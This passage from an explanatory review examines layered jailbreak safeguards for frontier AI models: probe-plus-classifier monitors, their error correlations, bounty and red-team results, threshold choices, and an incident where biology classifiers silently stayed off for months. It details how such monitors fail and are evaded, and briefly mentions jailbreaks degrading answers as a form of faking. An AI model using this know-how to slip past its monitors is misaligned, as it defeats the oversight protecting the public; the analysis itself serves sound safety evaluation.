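Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers less useful to attackers, which fits Hardt and colleagues' account of faking. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect for two kinds of jailbreak that the oldest system was vulnerable to. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32% under one jailbreak and 49% under the other. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

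The size of the fall in refusals depends on which figure is used for the oldest system. The researchers compare the new rate of 0.05% with 0.38%, a fall of 87%. Their comparison table gives 0.073% for the oldest system, which makes the fall only about a third. The figures probably differ because 0.38% comes from the original study, while 0.073% comes from a later implementation in its first week of use. In the table, the new system also refuses more often than its two immediate predecessors did.

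### Why the combination helped

Adding a second monitor improved results, even though experts who could overrule a rule usually did worse than the rule alone. One difference is that the combination is itself a fixed rule, which applies weights of 0.55 and 0.45 to every exchange that reaches the classifier. The experts decided case by case whether to follow the rule, and they made too many exceptions.

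The second monitor, the Haiku classifier, was also good, and slightly better than the probe at stopping attacks. Leli and Filskov's clinicians, by contrast, were much less accurate than the rule, so they were usually wrong when they disagreed with it.

The two monitors also err on different cases. On the red-teaming exchanges, the probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with the Haiku classifier's than the scores of two text classifiers had with each other. If two equally good scores each separate harmful from harmless cases by *d* standard deviations, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, their average separates the cases by

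*d* / √((1 + ρ) / 2)

If scores follow a bell curve, a monitor with a *d* of 3 and a false alarm rate of 0.1% catches 46% of harmful cases. Averaging its scores with those of another such monitor raises this to only 50% if their errors correlate at 0.9, but to 74% if they correlate at 0.3. Adding a probe, which needs little compute, can therefore help more than adding a second language model that reads the same text in much the same way.

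On the 7,000 exchanges, the probe and the Haiku classifier together did much better than either alone, and better than two text classifiers together. These results are somewhat too favourable, because the researchers chose the weights for each pair that worked best on the same exchanges. The overstatement is probably small for the probe and the Haiku classifier, since equal weights did nearly as well. This agrees with Dawes's finding that exact weights matter little, and with Blattberg and Hoch's recommendation to weight a model and a manager equally.

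Averaging may not be necessary. In the 2025 experiments by Cunningham and colleagues, the second classifier alone decided every case it received, and the pair still sometimes did better than that classifier by itself. A second monitor can apparently make the final decision without doing harm, as long as it is accurate and applies the same standard each time.

The probe's training resembles that of Goldberg's models of psychologists. In the tests on Sonnet 4, the researchers trained the probe to match the probabilities that a larger classifier, fine-tuned from Sonnet 4, had assigned to each exchange. But Goldberg's models did better than the psychologists by being more consistent, while the probe uses activations and is trained to match a classifier whose judgments don't vary with fatigue.

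Imitation does not seem to explain the probe's success, because training it on the original labels worked about as well. The probe and the Haiku classifier share training data, which may still cause a problem that Cronbach and Gleser described for models of judges. If the constitution leaves out some kind of harm, both may miss it, and averaging their scores will not help.

### Other two-stage monitors

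Google's cascade for Gemini has a similar structure, and *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of new research, says the two companies reached it independently. OpenAI uses two tiers to monitor for biological misuse. Cunningham and colleagues, drawing on OpenAI's 2025 documents for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, write that a fast classifier first checks whether a text is about biology. A second classifier, which uses more compute, examines only the texts that are.

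It is easier to detect whether a text is about biology than whether it is harmful. Someone who wants help with a pathogen may also find it harder to keep biology out of the conversation than to avoid suspicious phrasing. However, screening by topic also sends every biology student's homework to the larger classifier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the overall approach to safety as similar to that for earlier models in the series, with added measures against cyberattacks.

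Anthropic has extended its own design to cover cyberattacks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released in June, describes a probe that screens all traffic and a language-model classifier. Their combined verdicts determine whether a conversation is blocked. Blocked requests usually go to a less capable model. On a benchmark in which a model tries to exploit flaws in a web browser's code, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but after an average of 27 turns, by which point an agent could have done a lot.

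How strong these safeguards look depends on who attacks them:

| Attackers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bounty, on a similar system for Claude Opus 4.8 | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
| Private bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated red-teamer | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
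| UK AISI | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions, then some steps of longer attacks, but no reliable complete attack |

Bounty participants could not automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point after a block. UK AISI used both automated and manual methods and made progress within hours. It cautions that these were interim results and that the time it took does not measure how strong the safeguards are compared with others.

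Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, describes the same two stages. The probe now passes on whatever it flags as "cyber related" rather than "suspicious", the word used in the June description, which makes it sound closer to OpenAI's topic classifier. Anthropic also used linear probes to collect real conversations about finding software flaws, had a language model grade them, and used this sample to measure how often the safeguards block legitimate and harmful work. The sample leaves out any conversation the probes missed, so it can't show how much harmful traffic escapes them.

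A developer's choice of threshold can matter as much as the system's design. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because it considered one case of serious misuse far worse than many false alarms. Anthropic later rewrote the classifier's constitution to spell out harmless uses and retrained the classifier. In its tests, this cut the number of biology queries diverted to a weaker model by about 85%.

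### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic doesn't report how the biology update changed the catch rate, only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful research and on dual-use research, which could serve good or bad ends. So outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from a better classifier and how much from a more permissive one.

The 0.05% flag rate has a similar gap. In the paper it is the share of all queries that were flagged, while Anthropic's summary describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries. The two are nearly the same if harmful queries are rare, but neither measures how many of the flags were correct. At this rate, the system flags 500 exchanges in a million. If 100 of the million were harmful and the system caught them all, the other 400 flags would be false alarms. Only Anthropic can look at the flagged conversations, and it doesn't know how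 many harmful ones the system missed.

Outsiders also lack the training data, the thresholds and the red-teaming records, so they can't repeat the tests or check the language models that graded the answers. Some of this secrecy is for security reasons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says the company removes details from the public version partly to avoid helping attackers. Some outside testers, such as UK AISI, get access before a release, but the public sees only the findings Anthropic includes in its system cards.

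Red-teaming results can also go out of date quickly. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that an automated red-teaming system matched or beat the best human attack in all 24 comparisons, across eight questions and three generations of Anthropic's biology classifiers. The automated system took one to two days, while the human bounties ran for weeks or months. A count of human hours without a universal jailbreak, such as the 1,736 hours in the 2026 study, is therefore weaker evidence that a system can withstand attackers who have such tools.

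Finally, published tests can't show that a monitor is switched on. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that software faults could defeat safeguards as effectively as a jailbreak. A much larger failure came to light in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biology classifiers had not run for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers, which about 50,000 people could access. Nobody noticed because the setting that turned off the blocking had also turned off the record of flags.

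Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the contractors' messages for harmful biology. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, all but 62 of them from Anthropic's own teams or red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though this check couldn't detect anything Sonnet 5 had missed. Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely that other undiscovered failures of this kind existed. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but had not done so.
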